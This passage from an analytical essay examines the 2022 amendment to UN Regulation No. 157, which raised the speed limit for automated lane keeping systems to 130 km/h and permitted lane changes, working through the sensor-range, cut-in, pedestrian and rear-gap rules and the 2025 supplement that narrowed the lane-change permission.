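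In September 2022, after the vote but before the amended regulation entered into force, GRVA considered whether to write a document explaining how to interpret the regulation. The Dutch delegate said that experience should come first, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157 special interest group status report to GRVA* (2022). That was reasonable, since guidance is easier to write once people have had difficulties with the text. It is odd, though, that a delegate asked for experience before an explanatory document when none of the session reports from 2020 to 2022 shows a delegation asking for road experience before more than doubling the permitted speed.

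At the same session, the group responsible for data recorders said the main purpose of the recorder in automated cars was to provide data for evaluating and monitoring safety performance. That data would be available for later decisions. In April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the special interest group was still considering proposals from Germany and the carmakers' association on how approval authorities should share information about incidents.

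### The case for acting early

None of this makes the decision reckless, and waiting would have had drawbacks. Much of what a car needs at 130 km/h follows from physics. Braking distance increases with the square of speed, so with the same braking, a car needs about 4.7 times as much distance to stop from 130 km/h as from 60. Regulators can use this to calculate how far ahead the sensors must detect a stationary car, and more driving in traffic jams would not change the result.

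Driving in traffic jams is also a poor guide to some of the dangers at higher speed. In a slow queue, the car in front blocks the view of most of the road but usually meets any obstacle first, and collisions are usually minor. On an open motorway, the system may have to recognise a lost tyre or the end of a queue from well over a hundred metres away. A perfect record at 60 km/h would be weak evidence that it could do this, so a regulator that waited for such a record before raising the limit might have become overconfident.

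Drafting also takes time. If GRVA had waited to start until the first cars were due on the road in mid-2022, and had then needed the same 23 months, WP.29 would have voted in about mid-2024. Manufacturers would have gone two more years without knowing which sensors and manoeuvres a faster system would need. Raising the cap did not by itself put faster cars on the road, since each system still needed its own approval.

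These are good arguments for starting to draft in 2020 but weaker ones for voting in 2022, because WP.29 could have prepared the text and held it back until certain results were in. Observation is still needed even when a stopping distance can be calculated, because the calculation assumes a level of grip, and the French delegate had pointed out that grip changes with every new set of tyres. The time a distracted driver needs to take back control is also an assumption.

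Some of these things could have been observed in early cars at 60 km/h, such as how often drivers ignore a transition demand, how often the system mistakes a sleeping driver for an available one, or how often it hands back control without warning because a sensor has failed. Such failures also occur at 130 km/h, and the car travels more than twice as far while they last. Six months of data from one manufacturer would probably have been too little to measure the rarer failures, which is an argument for a later vote or a smaller first increase.

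Testing each car doesn't fill this gap, because the tests don't check whether the regulation's conditions are adequate. The decision that 130 km/h was acceptable therefore rested on the judgement of the people who wrote those conditions. They took care over it. The special interest group met fifteen times before GRVA adopted the text, national experts challenged one another's figures, and carmakers and suppliers disputed the performance model the group was considering.

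That expert review was useful, but the rule did not have to meet a set standard of evidence. The session reports do not specify which results would justify the higher limit or count against it. Germany made its proposal 17 months before the first approval, so the results could not have existed when the work began. For the move from 60 to 130 km/h, only a manufacturer seeking approval for a particular car had to produce evidence.

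## What the higher speed required

A manufacturer that wants approval for more than 60 km/h must fit longer-range sensors and enable the car to leave its lane before it stops. Above 60 km/h, however, the rule on following distance is less specific and the rule on pedestrians is weaker. WP.29 had no on-road results when it voted, so the case for 130 km/h depends largely on whether these conditions are adequate.

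### From 60 to 130 km/h

At 130 km/h a car has 4.7 times the kinetic energy it has at 60, and its braking distance grows by the same factor. The distance it covers in a fixed time, such as the ten seconds a driver has to respond to a transition demand, grows only in proportion to speed.

| | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in one second | 17 m | 36 m |
| Braking distance at 5 m/s² | 28 m | 130 m |
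| Distance covered in a ten-second transition demand | 167 m | 361 m |
| Distance of a minimum risk manoeuvre at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total distance if the driver never responds | about 200 m | about 520 m |

The totals apply if the car holds its speed for the full ten seconds, although the system may slow down earlier. At 130 km/h, they mean the system must give notice about half a kilometre before a planned motorway exit.

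At either speed, the system has to deal with an obstacle in the lane without the driver's help, because the driver may take ten seconds to respond. A car with the minimum sensor range for its speed reaches an object at the edge of that range in about four seconds at 130 km/h and just under three at 60 km/h. The requirement that the system stop for a stationary vehicle, a stationary road user or a blocked lane did not change when the speed limit rose.

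### How far ahead the sensors must reach

The original United Nations text required every system to have a forward detection range of at least 46 metres. The amended text keeps that minimum for speeds up to 60 km/h and raises it for faster systems, based on braking at 5 m/s².

| Declared speed (km/h) | Required range (m) | Braking distance at 5 m/s² (m) | Braking distance plus half a second of travel (m) |
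|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 46 | 28 | 36 |
| 70 | 50 | 38 | 48 |
| 80 | 60 | 49 | 60 |
| 90 | 75 | 63 | 75 |
| 100 | 90 | 77 | 91 |
| 110 | 110 | 93 | 109 |
| 120 | 130 | 111 | 128 |
| 130 | 150 | 130 | 148 |

Only the first two columns come from the regulation, which does not print a formula. The required range is close to the braking distance plus about half a second of travel at full speed:

range = v² / (2 × 5) + 0.5 × v

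Here v is the speed in metres per second. At 100 km/h, v is 27.8, so braking takes 77 metres and half a second of travel adds 14, which gives 91 metres against the required 90. From 70 to 130 km/h, the formula comes within 3 metres of the required distance in every row. The half second is inferred from those distances, though, and the drafters may have reached them in another way.

If the reconstruction is right, half a second is a tight allowance, but it doesn't have to include the time the system takes to recognise a target. The regulation defines detection range as the distance at which the system can reliably recognise a target and generate a control signal, so recognition is already complete at 150 metres. The half second presumably covers the time the brakes take to build up force, plus a small margin.

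The 60 km/h row doesn't fit the formula, which gives 36 metres instead of 46. Getting 46 metres would require an allowance of 1.1 seconds or gentler braking, at about 3.7 m/s². Either way, the original requirement left a larger margin than the new ones. Going from 60 to 70 km/h adds 10 metres to the braking distance but only 4 metres to the required range. If the drafters had kept the older margin, they would have required about 170 metres at 130 km/h with the longer allowance, or about 194 metres with the gentler braking.

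This matters less on a dry road, because most cars can brake much harder than 5 m/s². At 8 m/s², a car stops from 130 km/h in about 82 metres, so it can wait nearly two seconds before braking and still stop within its 150 metres. The regulation counts any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, so the table in effect requires a car to be able to stop for a stationary object without one. According to GlobalAutoRegs, 5 m/s² is also the minimum braking performance that a separate UN regulation sets for lorries and buses. Even a heavy vehicle whose brakes only just pass should manage the rate that the table assumes.

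Stopping in time is harder on slippery roads. Neither the range nor the braking rate is achievable in all conditions, so the regulation requires the system to reduce its maximum speed to match the range and braking it actually has. By the same formula, a system that detects objects at 150 metres would have to slow to about 103 km/h on a surface that allows only 3 m/s², and to about 85 km/h if it allows only 2. This partly answers the French delegate's point about tyres. But the system often can't measure grip until a wheel begins to slip, and the regulation prescribes no method for estimating it beforehand. The manufacturer proposes a strategy, which the technical service has to approve.

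The manufacturer must also provide evidence that wear and ageing will not reduce the sensors' range below the minimum during the system's life. The car runs its own checks, for example by confirming after each start that it has detected at least one object at or beyond the declared distance, which is at least 150 metres for a 130 km/h system.

These figures took time to agree on. Sweden commented on the forward range in March 2021, according to the United Nations list of documents. France's proposal for speeds up to 130 km/h, which GlobalAutoRegs also lists, is dated 10 September. Another proposal on the range followed six days later.

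### When another car cuts in

A long detection range is of little use if a lorry moves into the lane just ahead. The regulation therefore specifies how close a slower vehicle may be when it cuts in before the system is excused from avoiding it. It measures closeness as time to collision, meaning the gap divided by the difference in speed. The system must avoid the crash if

time to collision > v_rel / (2 × 6) + 0.35

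where v_rel is the difference in speed in metres per second and the answer is in seconds. The measurement applies when the intruder's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking.

The formula is another stopping-distance calculation. Relative to the faster car, the intruder is an obstacle approaching at v_rel. To avoid hitting it, the faster car only has to slow to the intruder's speed, not stop. If it brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds, the gap shrinks by 0.35 × v_rel during the delay and by v_rel² / (2 × 6) during braking. Dividing the total by v_rel gives the formula.

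If a car is travelling at 130 km/h and a lorry pulls out in front of it at 80 km/h, the difference is 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. The threshold is then 1.16 + 0.35, or about 1.5 seconds, which at that closing speed is a gap of 21 metres. If the gap is larger, the system must avoid a collision. If it is only 15 metres, a car that brakes exactly as the formula assumes would still be going about 30 km/h faster than the lorry when it hit.

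The duty has two further conditions. The vehicle cutting in must keep a steady speed, so the rule does not cover a lorry that pulls out and then brakes. Its sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the measurement. In the example, the gap shrinks by 10 metres in that time, so the lorry would have begun to drift when it was about 31 metres ahead. If these conditions are not met, the system can fail to avoid a crash without breaching the regulation, but it must not switch itself off or unreasonably change how it controls the car.

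WP.29 left this formula unchanged in 2022. It depends only on the difference in speed, so a 60 km/h car and a vehicle cutting in at 10 km/h give the same 21 metres as the car and lorry above. The higher cap allows larger differences. When a vehicle moves off the hard shoulder at 40 km/h in front of a 130 km/h car, the system has to avoid it only if the gap is at least about 61 metres. Under the old limit, the required gap could not exceed 29 metres for any vehicle moving forwards. The duty to avoid a collision still applies at the new speeds, but it covers fewer of the mistakes that other drivers make.

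### A better fallback for a faster car

The amendment allows speeds above 60 km/h only for systems that can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, so the larger permission requires a better fallback. This is because a car that stops in its lane is a hazard to the traffic behind. A following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react to the stationary car and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 53 metres to stop from 60 km/h, but 185 metres from 130 km/h. Around a bend, or behind a lorry that swerves at the last moment, that driver may not have 185 metres of clear road.

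With the fallback in place, a car whose driver falls ill in the middle lane at 130 km/h could behave as follows.

1. The system issues a transition demand and keeps driving for at least ten seconds.
2. When the driver doesn't respond, it turns on the hazard lights and begins to slow down, normally at no more than 4 m/s².
3. It usually waits at least three seconds before starting to change lanes. If it brakes at the full 4 m/s² during that time, its speed falls from 130 to about 87 km/h. It may start earlier if the hard shoulder is about to end, or if it can move over as safely as in ordinary driving.
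4. When it finds a safe gap, it replaces the hazard lights with the indicator, moves over and turns the hazard lights back on. It can do this more than once to get across several lanes.
5. It stops on the hard shoulder. If the shoulder is too narrow for the whole car, the car may stop on the lane marking.

The regulation requires the system to be able to do this but doesn't guarantee that it will. The system has to choose the place that reduces risk the most in the circumstances, which may be its own lane in dense traffic or on a road without a shoulder.

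A fault can also remove the fallback when the car needs it. The system may change lanes only if no failure limits its ability to do so safely, so a car whose rear sensors have stopped working may have to stay in its lane. If a fault prevents the system from meeting the regulation's requirements, the system must immediately ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, a car approved for 130 km/h could still stop in a fast lane, which the coupling rule is supposed to make less likely.

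The rule also depends on the speed of the automated car, although much of the danger comes from the speed of other traffic. A system limited to 60 km/h may stop in its lane even if the traffic jam has cleared and other cars are approaching at 130 km/h. The drafters accepted this in 2020, and the amendment did not change it.

Even so, the coupling is one of the better ideas in the amendment. To get the higher speed, a manufacturer must show that its car drives well when everything works and also provide another fallback for when the driver fails to respond. The requirement covers only emergency lane changes, so a manufacturer could sell a 130 km/h system that never overtakes. At the September 2020 session where Germany presented its proposals, the British delegate was already preparing a proposal for lane changes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, according to GlobalAutoRegs. NTSEL, a Japanese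 vehicle-safety laboratory, submitted a study of these lane changes a year later.

### Following distance

In the original text, the table of minimum distances to the vehicle in front covered every permitted speed. The amended text keeps the same values for cars and gives longer distances for lorries and buses, but the table still ends at 60 km/h. Above that speed, only national rules set a minimum.

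In the table, the time gap grows by a tenth of a second for every 10 km/h. Extended to 130 km/h, the table would require a gap of 2.3 seconds, or 83 metres. A national two-second rule would require 72 metres at that speed, and a one-second rule only 36. The required distance can even shrink as the car speeds up. At 60 km/h the car must leave 27 metres, but at 61 km/h in a country with a one-second rule, the legal minimum would be 17 metres.

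There was a reasonable case for leaving the matter to national law. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Korean delegate had pointed out in February 2021 that traffic rules govern time gaps. An ALKS has to obey those rules anyway, so a UN minimum shorter than the legal one would have added nothing. A much longer one might have led other drivers to keep pulling into the space, forcing the automated car to drop back each time.

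A separate requirement limits how far a manufacturer can exploit a lenient national rule on following distance. The system must avoid hitting the car in front even if that car brakes as hard as it can, unless it has just cut in too closely. Suppose the car in front can brake at 9 m/s² and the automated car at only 7. From 130 km/h, the automated car needs 21 metres more to stop. If it takes half a second to react, it travels another 18 metres before it begins to brake. It would need a gap of 39 metres, more than the 36 that a one-second rule allows. At 60 km/h, it would need only about 13 metres.

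A manufacturer that followed a one-second rule could still fail the braking requirement, and would then have to choose a longer gap. The regulation has replaced a number that anyone could check with a result that depends on assumptions about two cars' brakes. A competent authority should be able to test those assumptions, but different authorities may choose different ones.

The amendment also required the system to limit string instability in the traffic behind it when restoring its distance after a disturbance. At motorway speed, an automated car that keeps a legal distance but reacts abruptly could cause a crash several cars back without being involved in it.

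### Pedestrians and drivers on the wrong side

Pedestrians are banned from the roads where an ALKS may operate, but people sometimes get out of broken-down cars. The original text required the system, at any speed up to its selected limit, to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crossed in front of the car. This applied only if the pedestrian was crossing at no more than 5 km/h and the car would hit them within 0.2 metres of its centre line.

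The amended text keeps that duty in full only up to 60 km/h. At higher speeds, once the system detects someone crossing, it must "implement strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". The amendment removed no existing protection, since no approved system could drive faster than 60 km/h before. But the old rule required a car to be able to avoid a crossing pedestrian at any speed it was allowed to drive, and the amended rule does not.

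Geometry explains part of the change. By the formula for detection range, a car travelling at 60 km/h and braking at 5 m/s² must begin to react 36 metres, or about 2.2 seconds, before it would reach a pedestrian. Someone walking at 5 km/h covers 3 metres in that time, so they are probably at the edge of the lane or just outside it when the car must react. At 130 km/h the car must react 4.1 seconds ahead, when the person is still nearly 6 metres from the centre of its path, perhaps at the far edge of the hard shoulder. The system would have to predict whether someone beside the road is about to step onto it, because braking hard for everyone standing next to a broken-down car would endanger the traffic behind.

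This argument doesn't justify a sudden change at 60 km/h, because a car at 70 needs only about 11 metres more to stop. The argument also doesn't apply to a person who crosses from the central barrier towards the slow lane. That person is already visible on the carriageway when the car is 150 metres away. By the formula, a car at 130 km/h can just about stop in time, provided its sensors can recognise a pedestrian from as far away as they recognise a vehicle.

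The drafters could have handled pedestrians the way they handled cars that cut in, by requiring the system to avoid hitting anyone who has been visible on the carriageway for a minimum time. That time would increase with speed, reaching about four seconds at 130 km/h. This would have kept a firm duty wherever the car could physically meet it. Pedestrians standing still in the lane already have this protection, because the duty to stop for a stationary road user applies at every permitted speed, but the current text gives less protection to those who are walking.

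A soft duty is easier to defend in the case of wrong-way drivers. The original text had no specific rule about them. The amended text requires the system to have strategies for reacting to an oncoming vehicle in its lane, with the aim of "mitigating the effects of a potential collision". Two cars travelling towards each other at 130 km/h close a gap of 150 metres in about two seconds. If the automated car brakes at 5 m/s² after half a second, it slows by only around 30 km/h before the impact. Even a complete stop wouldn't prevent the crash, because the other car keeps coming. Swerving might prevent it if the next lane is clear, but the system couldn't meet a general duty to avoid the collision.

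### Whether the safety standard stayed the same

The general standard, which rules out unreasonable risk and foreseeable, preventable collisions, stayed the same. It rules out fewer collisions at 130 km/h than at 60 because fewer are preventable. The amendment also added duties, including one to show "anticipatory behaviour" when a situation with a pedestrian or a cutting-in vehicle could become critical. On this view, the softer wording above 60 km/h accurately describes what any driver, human or automated, can achieve at those speeds.

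A person who turns the system on at 130 km/h would probably have driven at 130 km/h otherwise, so the relevant comparison is with a human driving at that speed, not with the same system in a traffic jam. The regulation's definition of unreasonable risk uses the same comparison. A system could therefore cause more serious injuries per crash at 130 km/h than at 60 and still meet the same standard, as long as careful human drivers do no better at 130.

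The problem lies in the specific duties, which turn the general standard into something an authority can check. An authority can establish whether a car at 60 km/h hits a crossing dummy, but it is much less clear what would count as a failure to "implement strategies". One manufacturer might program its car to slow from 130 to 80 km/h whenever it detects a person walking towards the carriageway. Another might program its car to brake only once the person enters the lane. Both approaches are strategies, but even if the first car braked no further, it would reach the person with well under half the kinetic energy it had at 130 km/h. If an authority accepts the second strategy, mutual recognition extends that approval to every country that applies the regulation.

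The benchmark of the competent and careful driver may not close this gap, because the regulation applies it to conditions that the rules on stopping and collision avoidance do not specify. Those rules do mention pedestrians when the car is travelling above 60 km/h, so a manufacturer could argue that it needs only to have strategies for them. An authority could answer that the same paragraph begins with an unqualified duty to avoid hitting crossing pedestrians, and that the ban on preventable collisions applies everywhere. The authority probably has the better argument, but it would not have needed to make that argument under the original text.

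The higher speed limit therefore weakened the measurable requirements more than the general promise. The duty to stop did not change, and the fallback improved. But the sensors have a smaller margin than the original rule gave them at 60 km/h, the following distance depends on the country, and the firm duty towards crossing pedestrians ends at less than half the permitted speed. To keep the standard constant, a regulator could have required a result wherever the car's sensors and brakes can achieve one, and used "strategies" only for the remaining cases.

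## Automated lane changes as a different kind of permission

Raising the 60 km/h limit to 130 lets a car keep doing what it did before, with less time for each decision, while permitting lane changes lets it do something that the original regulation prohibited altogether. While an ALKS stays in its lane, most dangers begin with somebody else, such as a driver who cuts in or brakes suddenly. When the automated car changes lanes, it cuts in itself and depends on the driver behind to notice and leave room.

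The distinction also affects what regulators can learn from a narrower permission. A system's record in traffic jams gives at least some indication of how well it follows a lane, but even years of driving in one lane reveal nothing about how it would choose a gap in another. WP.29 allowed higher speeds and lane changes with a single vote, but the amended United Nations text treats lane changing as a separate ability. If a car's system can change lanes, its approval mark includes the letters "LC". The mark does not show the declared speed.

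### When the system may cross a lane marking

A regular lane change is one that an ALKS makes in ordinary driving. The system needs a reason to make one, such as overtaking a slower vehicle, leaving a lane that is blocked ahead or obeying a traffic rule. It may only move into a normal traffic lane or a hard shoulder temporarily open to traffic, and it must predict that it will finish the change before a queue stops the vehicle between two lanes.

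A minimum-risk lane change is part of a minimum risk manoeuvre and takes the car to a safer stopping place. It is the only kind of lane change that the regulation requires for speeds above 60 km/h.

An evasive lane crossing is a swerve to avoid an imminent collision. The regulation allows it only if it is at least as safe as braking, and the system must aim not to need one for a hazard already within range of its sensors. A manufacturer therefore can't plan on swerving to make up for braking too late. The swerve also must not force a driver in the next lane to slow down "unmanageably", which the regulation doesn't define numerically.

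The car may also edge over a lane marking to open a corridor for emergency vehicles or to get around something partly blocking its lane. It is then supposed to return to its lane.

Regular and minimum-risk lane changes follow the same procedure:

1. The system turns on the indicator.
2. It suspends the function that keeps the car in its lane.
3. The car moves sideways towards the marking.
4. It crosses. This part, called the lane change manoeuvre, starts when the front tyre passes the outer edge of the marking and ends when the rear wheels are fully across.
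5. The system resumes lane keeping in the new lane.
6. It turns off the indicator.

The sideways movement should be continuous, with no more than 1 m/s² of lateral acceleration beyond what a bend requires. The system can abandon the manoeuvre and steer back if the situation changes and traffic permits. During a regular lane change, it may not brake harder than 2 m/s² unless a collision threatens, because the car has just taken up part of the gap in front of the driver behind.

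The system must also monitor the lane beyond the one it is entering. On a three-lane motorway, a car using ALKS in the right-hand lane and another car in the left-hand lane may both move towards the middle. The system has to judge the other driver's intentions from the indicator, the car's movement and the surrounding traffic. If its sensors can't read indicators in part of the far lane, it generally may not start crossing into the middle lane while another vehicle is in that part, unless that vehicle's movement clearly poses no conflict.

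### How far behind the car must see

The system should aim not to make an approaching driver brake at all, particularly when it is changing lanes only to overtake. Where traffic makes some braking unavoidable, the approaching driver must be able to keep a safe gap by braking at no more than 3.0 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds after the automated car begins to cross the lane marking. The gap must never fall below the distance the automated car travels in one second.

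The 0.4-second allowance applies only if the sensors have had the approaching vehicle in full view for at least a second while the automated car was already drifting towards the marking. This gives the other driver about 1.4 seconds of visible warning, since 0.4 seconds alone seems too short for a human to react. Without that second of drifting, the allowance after the crossing begins is 1.4 seconds. National traffic rules take precedence if they are more specific.

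These numbers give the minimum distance to the approaching vehicle:

distance = 0.4 × Δv + Δv² / 6 + 1.0 × v

Here v is the speed of the ALKS car and Δv is how much faster the other vehicle is going, both in metres per second. In the 0.4 seconds before the other driver brakes, the gap shrinks by 0.4 × Δv. As the other driver then slows to the ALKS car's speed at 3 m/s², the gap shrinks by a further Δv² / (2 × 3). The last term is the one-second gap that must remain.

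Often the system sees nobody behind. It can't treat this as an empty lane, because a fast car may be just out of range. The rule therefore requires it to assume that a vehicle is at the very edge of its rear sensor range, travelling at the speed limit plus 30 km/h or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. On a motorway with a limit of 130 km/h, both figures are 160. The rear sensors must then reach at least this far:

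| Speed of the ALKS car | Speed the other car must lose | Gap closed while it brakes | Total distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 100 km/h | 129 m | 156 m |
| 80 km/h | 80 km/h | 82 m | 113 m |
| 100 km/h | 60 km/h | 46 m | 81 m |
| 130 km/h | 30 km/h | 12 m | 51 m |

The slower car needs to see farther because the braking term depends on the square of the speed difference. If the ALKS car pulls out at 60 km/h, the approaching driver has to slow by 100 km/h, compared with only 30 if it pulls out at 130. The one-second gap grows from 17 to 36 metres as the ALKS car speeds up, but this is small compared with the fall in braking distance. By the formula, the total distance keeps falling until the two cars are within about 6.5 km/h of each other.

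The forward sensors, by contrast, need a longer range for a higher declared speed. The regulation gives no table of minimum ranges for the rear, so the manufacturer declares a range and the formula determines when the system may change lanes. A system that can detect cars 90 metres behind it may change lanes at 100 km/h but not at 80. If it is stuck behind a lorry at 80 km/h, it has to stay there, even though it could safely have pulled out earlier at a higher speed. In dense traffic, the assumption about an approaching car's speed seldom matters, because the sensors usually detect a car close behind and the system can use its actual speed. If that car is no faster than the ALKS vehicle, it only needs to be as far back as the distance it travels in one second.

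During a minimum risk manoeuvre the rule allows smaller gaps. The assumed braking rises to 3.7 m/s². If the indicator has been on for three seconds and the car has been visibly drifting for one, the allowance for reaction time falls to zero. For a move towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder, a gap of half a second is enough. If the ALKS car is doing 80 km/h and another is approaching at 110, a regular lane change requires 37 metres between them, but a minimum-risk one may need only about 20. The system also only has to "aim" to stay within these limits. These looser requirements are sensible when the alternative is to stop in a live lane, but they would be hard to justify for overtaking.

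### Motorways without a speed limit

The assumption about unseen traffic works poorly on the parts of the German motorway network that have no speed limit, only a recommended speed of 130 km/h. Adding 30 km/h to a limit of 130 covers most drivers who speed. Where there is no limit to add to, the system assumes 160 km/h, but a driver behind can lawfully be going much faster.

If the approaching car is travelling at 200 km/h, the formula requires 284 metres when the ALKS car drives at 60 km/h, 167 metres at 100 and 107 metres at 130. These distances are roughly twice those required when the approaching car is travelling at 160 km/h. If it is travelling at 250 km/h, even an ALKS car driving at 130 would need about 235 metres.

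Under the assumption, a rear range of 81 metres is just enough for a system to change lanes at 100 km/h. Such a system could detect nothing behind and start to cross while a car approaching at 200 km/h is just beyond that range. If that driver reacts in 0.4 seconds and brakes at the 3 m/s² the rule assumes, the car hits the ALKS car while still going about 68 km/h faster. To avoid contact, the driver must brake at about 5.5 m/s², or harder after a slower reaction.

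The system might notice the approaching car a moment later and steer back. A manufacturer could also fit sensors with a longer range, and once they detect a car travelling at 200 km/h, the system has to use that car's actual speed. The regulation separately prohibits a lane change that causes a collision with a vehicle in the automated car's predicted path, so an authority could refuse approval to a system that relied on the minimum. But the numerical rule allowed such a system, and the paragraph that sets the 160 km/h figure gives no reason for it.

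Rear detection was an issue from the start. GlobalAutoRegs lists an amendment to Germany's original 2020 lane-change draft that covered the rear detection range, the tests for it and the point at which a lane change becomes critical. On 9 December 2021, less than two months before GRVA agreed to send the text for a vote, Japan submitted a paper on the "criterion definition for regular lane change", according to the United Nations list of documents.

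### The permission becomes narrower

In 2022 the drafters were more cautious about lorries and buses. A footnote allowed only passenger cars and vans to start a regular lane change, and required GRVA to review that restriction before 1 September 2024.

Eleven days after that date, Germany submitted a draft that, according to GlobalAutoRegs, would have prohibited the heaviest buses and lorries from making regular lane changes into lanes without a speed limit. The formula requires the longest gaps when a slow vehicle pulls out in front of a much faster one. A lorry that pulls out at 80 km/h needs a gap of 113 metres if the car behind is doing 160 km/h and about 220 metres if it is doing 200 km/h.

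By November 2024 the proposal had grown to cover cars as well. Germany's formal version, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, allowed regular lane changes only on roads where the system can "assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle". Heavy vehicles could make them only on roads where the speed in the target lane is "limited for all vehicle categories". The words "all vehicle categories" matter because a motorway may have a speed limit for lorries but none for cars, and the speed of the cars makes pulling out dangerous.

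According to GlobalAutoRegs, GRVA took up the proposal in January 2025 as the review of the footnote and agreed to return to it. Japan wanted simpler wording, and the carmakers' and suppliers' associations submitted their own amendments. The final text also included an unrelated British clarification about the system's status after the engine starts. WP.29 adopted the text in June 2025 as Supplement 4 to the 01 series. GlobalAutoRegs reports that 37 of the 59 parties applying the regulation were present, and all voted in favour.

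For cars, regulators narrowed this permission three years after the vote that created it. The new condition depends on the system's own ability instead of an assumption about other drivers. On a motorway without a speed limit, a manufacturer now has to show that its car can cope with the speeds that occur there, or keep it in its lane. But "assess and handle" is harder to check than 160 km/h, and two authorities could reasonably disagree about whether 200 metres of rear vision is enough.

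The supplement probably loosened the rules for heavy vehicles, although GlobalAutoRegs describes it as restricting their lane changes. The 2022 footnote had ruled out regular lane changes by lorries and buses on every road. If the new condition replaced the footnote, as the January discussion suggests, the heaviest vehicles gained permission to overtake on motorways with a general speed limit. The condition doesn't mention smaller lorries and minibuses, which the footnote also covered, so they may now fall under the same rule as cars.

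GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the German drafts mention no crash, near miss or test result. Anyone who compared 160 km/h with the speeds that German law allows could have seen the gap in the rule, but it was the review date in the provision for lorries that made delegates look at the subject again. The provision for cars had no review date and was corrected only because the lorry provision had one. This supports writing review dates into permissions when they are granted.

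The narrowing took about nine months from Germany's first draft to the vote, compared with 23 months for the amendment that raised the speed limit. But the text was far shorter, and Germany, the country with the most to gain from overtaking at high speed, was asking for the restriction. A proposal opposed by Germany and its carmakers would have been a harder test. A supplement also does not by itself withdraw approvals that authorities have already granted.

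### Lane changes in real traffic

*Impact of automated driving regulations on traffic flow* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2024) applied the regulation's gap formula to 7,832 lane changes by human drivers on motorways near Cologne. In 43 per cent of them, the car crossed the marking with a smaller gap than an ALKS would have needed. The regulation therefore requires larger gaps than many drivers leave, at least when the system can detect the approaching vehicle.

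The researchers, most of whom work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also simulated a busy stretch of road, varying the share of vehicles that followed the ALKS rule from none to all. They ran each mix 30 times. Even with 20 per cent of vehicles following the rule, traffic was less dense and faster on average, and the number of lane changes stayed about the same. This is probably because fewer drivers had to brake for somebody cutting in, which left more usable gaps. The result counts against the worry that cautious automated cars would obstruct everyone else. But the model covered only 434 metres of congested motorway over about 20 minutes, and the simulated car drivers' preferred speed averaged 108 km/h, so it is little help in judging what happens when a car approaches at 200 km/h.

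In *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes*, Mattas, Vass and colleagues (2025) measured lane changes by actual systems on a highway near Nashville. They drove six instrumented cars there for a week in autumn 2024. All six were supervised Level 2 cars, and the systems in five of them could change lanes on that road. The team identified 692 lane changes, including manual ones. In 161 of them, another instrumented car was less than 100 metres behind in the target lane.

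Each system moved sideways in nearly the same way every time, whereas the human drivers varied. Most of the systems took seven seconds or more, but one car completed the whole manoeuvre in about five. Neither its drivers nor its passengers complained.

The gaps were less reassuring, though only three of the cars produced enough data to assess them. All three sometimes started to move over with less room than UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance, would require, and so did the human drivers. Most of the drivers behind braked gently or hardly at all, but in one case a car cut in so sharply that the driver behind had to brake harder than 3 m/s², and the people in the vehicles judged it unsafe. The researchers did not try to repeat this on a public road, but because the system behaved so predictably, they assumed that its customers encounter the same thing.

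A driver who misjudges a gap may leave more room next time. Consistency makes a good automated system easier to approve, but it also means that every car with the same software will repeat a bad decision about gaps whenever the same conditions occur.

These cars were built for the American market, where the UN rules don't apply, so their short gaps are not violations and do not show how an approved ALKS would behave. The study also allowed 1.4 seconds for the other driver's reaction, counted from the first sideways movement, while Regulation No. 157 usually allows 0.4 seconds from the moment the car crosses the marking. The tests do show that, without such rules, manufacturers have sold systems that accept gaps a UN authority would reject. They also show why these systems need a human supervisor, who can step in when the system misjudges a gap. Nobody has to be watching in an ALKS, so safety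 in that situation depends on the rule on approaching traffic alone.

### Motorcycles

To change lanes safely, a system must detect approaching vehicles, and motorcycles are narrow and easy to miss. In October 2016, the Federation of European Motorcyclists' Associations (FEMA) was concerned that developers were not testing assistance systems with motorcycles in mind. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, then ran tests. According to FEMA's *United Nations will allow automated cars to manoeuvre at higher speeds* (2022), the cars could detect motorcycles, but their adaptive cruise control responded poorly to riders near the edge of the lane, and in many of the tests the driver had to step in to prevent a collision.

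The 2022 amendment addressed much of this. It requires manufacturers to run the tests, including those of lane changes and rear sensors, with a motorcycle as the target as well as a car. FEMA, which had asked for such tests for years, welcomed the amendment. Its general secretary, Dolf Willigers, added that the federation would watch for manufacturers taking "short cuts" in testing, and that motorcycle safety must have the highest priority when automated cars change lanes at high speed.

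Some of the concern remains reasonable. RDW's difficulty was with riders at the edge of a lane, which is also where motorcyclists ride when they pass between two rows of cars. The rule on approaching traffic protects a vehicle "in the target lane", and a rider on the line between lanes does not fit that description well. The general ban on causing a collision with any road user still applies, but it doesn't specify a distance the system must keep.

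### One amendment or two

There were practical reasons to deal with speed and lane changes together. The faster system needed lane changes as a fallback anyway. Emergency and ordinary lane changes use the same sensors and sequence of steps, so drafting separate rules for each would have been wasteful. A 130 km/h system that could never overtake would also spend much of its time behind slower lorries.

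None of this required WP.29 to permit both kinds of lane change at once. The footnote on heavy vehicles allowed lorries and buses to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre but not to overtake, the same distinction the American delegate had wanted for all vehicles in 2021. The drafters could have extended the footnote to cars, kept the same review date and still raised the speed limit in 2022.

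Waiting would have been of little use unless somebody collected evidence in the meantime. Emergency lane changes are too rare to teach much about overtaking, and regular ones produce no data while they are banned. But UN Regulation No. 79, on steering, already allowed driver-assistance systems in Europe to change lanes under supervision, with a similar rule on the distance to the car behind. Regulators could have made permission for regular automated lane changes depend on measurements from those cars, such as how much room the systems left, how hard other drivers had to brake, and how often the supervising driver intervened. A supervised trial of a new kind of action is a better guide than a long record of doing something else. The Nashville tests were a small trial of that sort, and they took place more than two years after the vote.

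## Evidence required before approval

A manufacturer has to convince only one approval authority that its system is safe enough at 130 km/h, so much depends on what that authority's checks can detect. The authority reads the manufacturer's safety documents, witnesses tests on a closed track and takes the car onto public roads.

### What counts as safe enough

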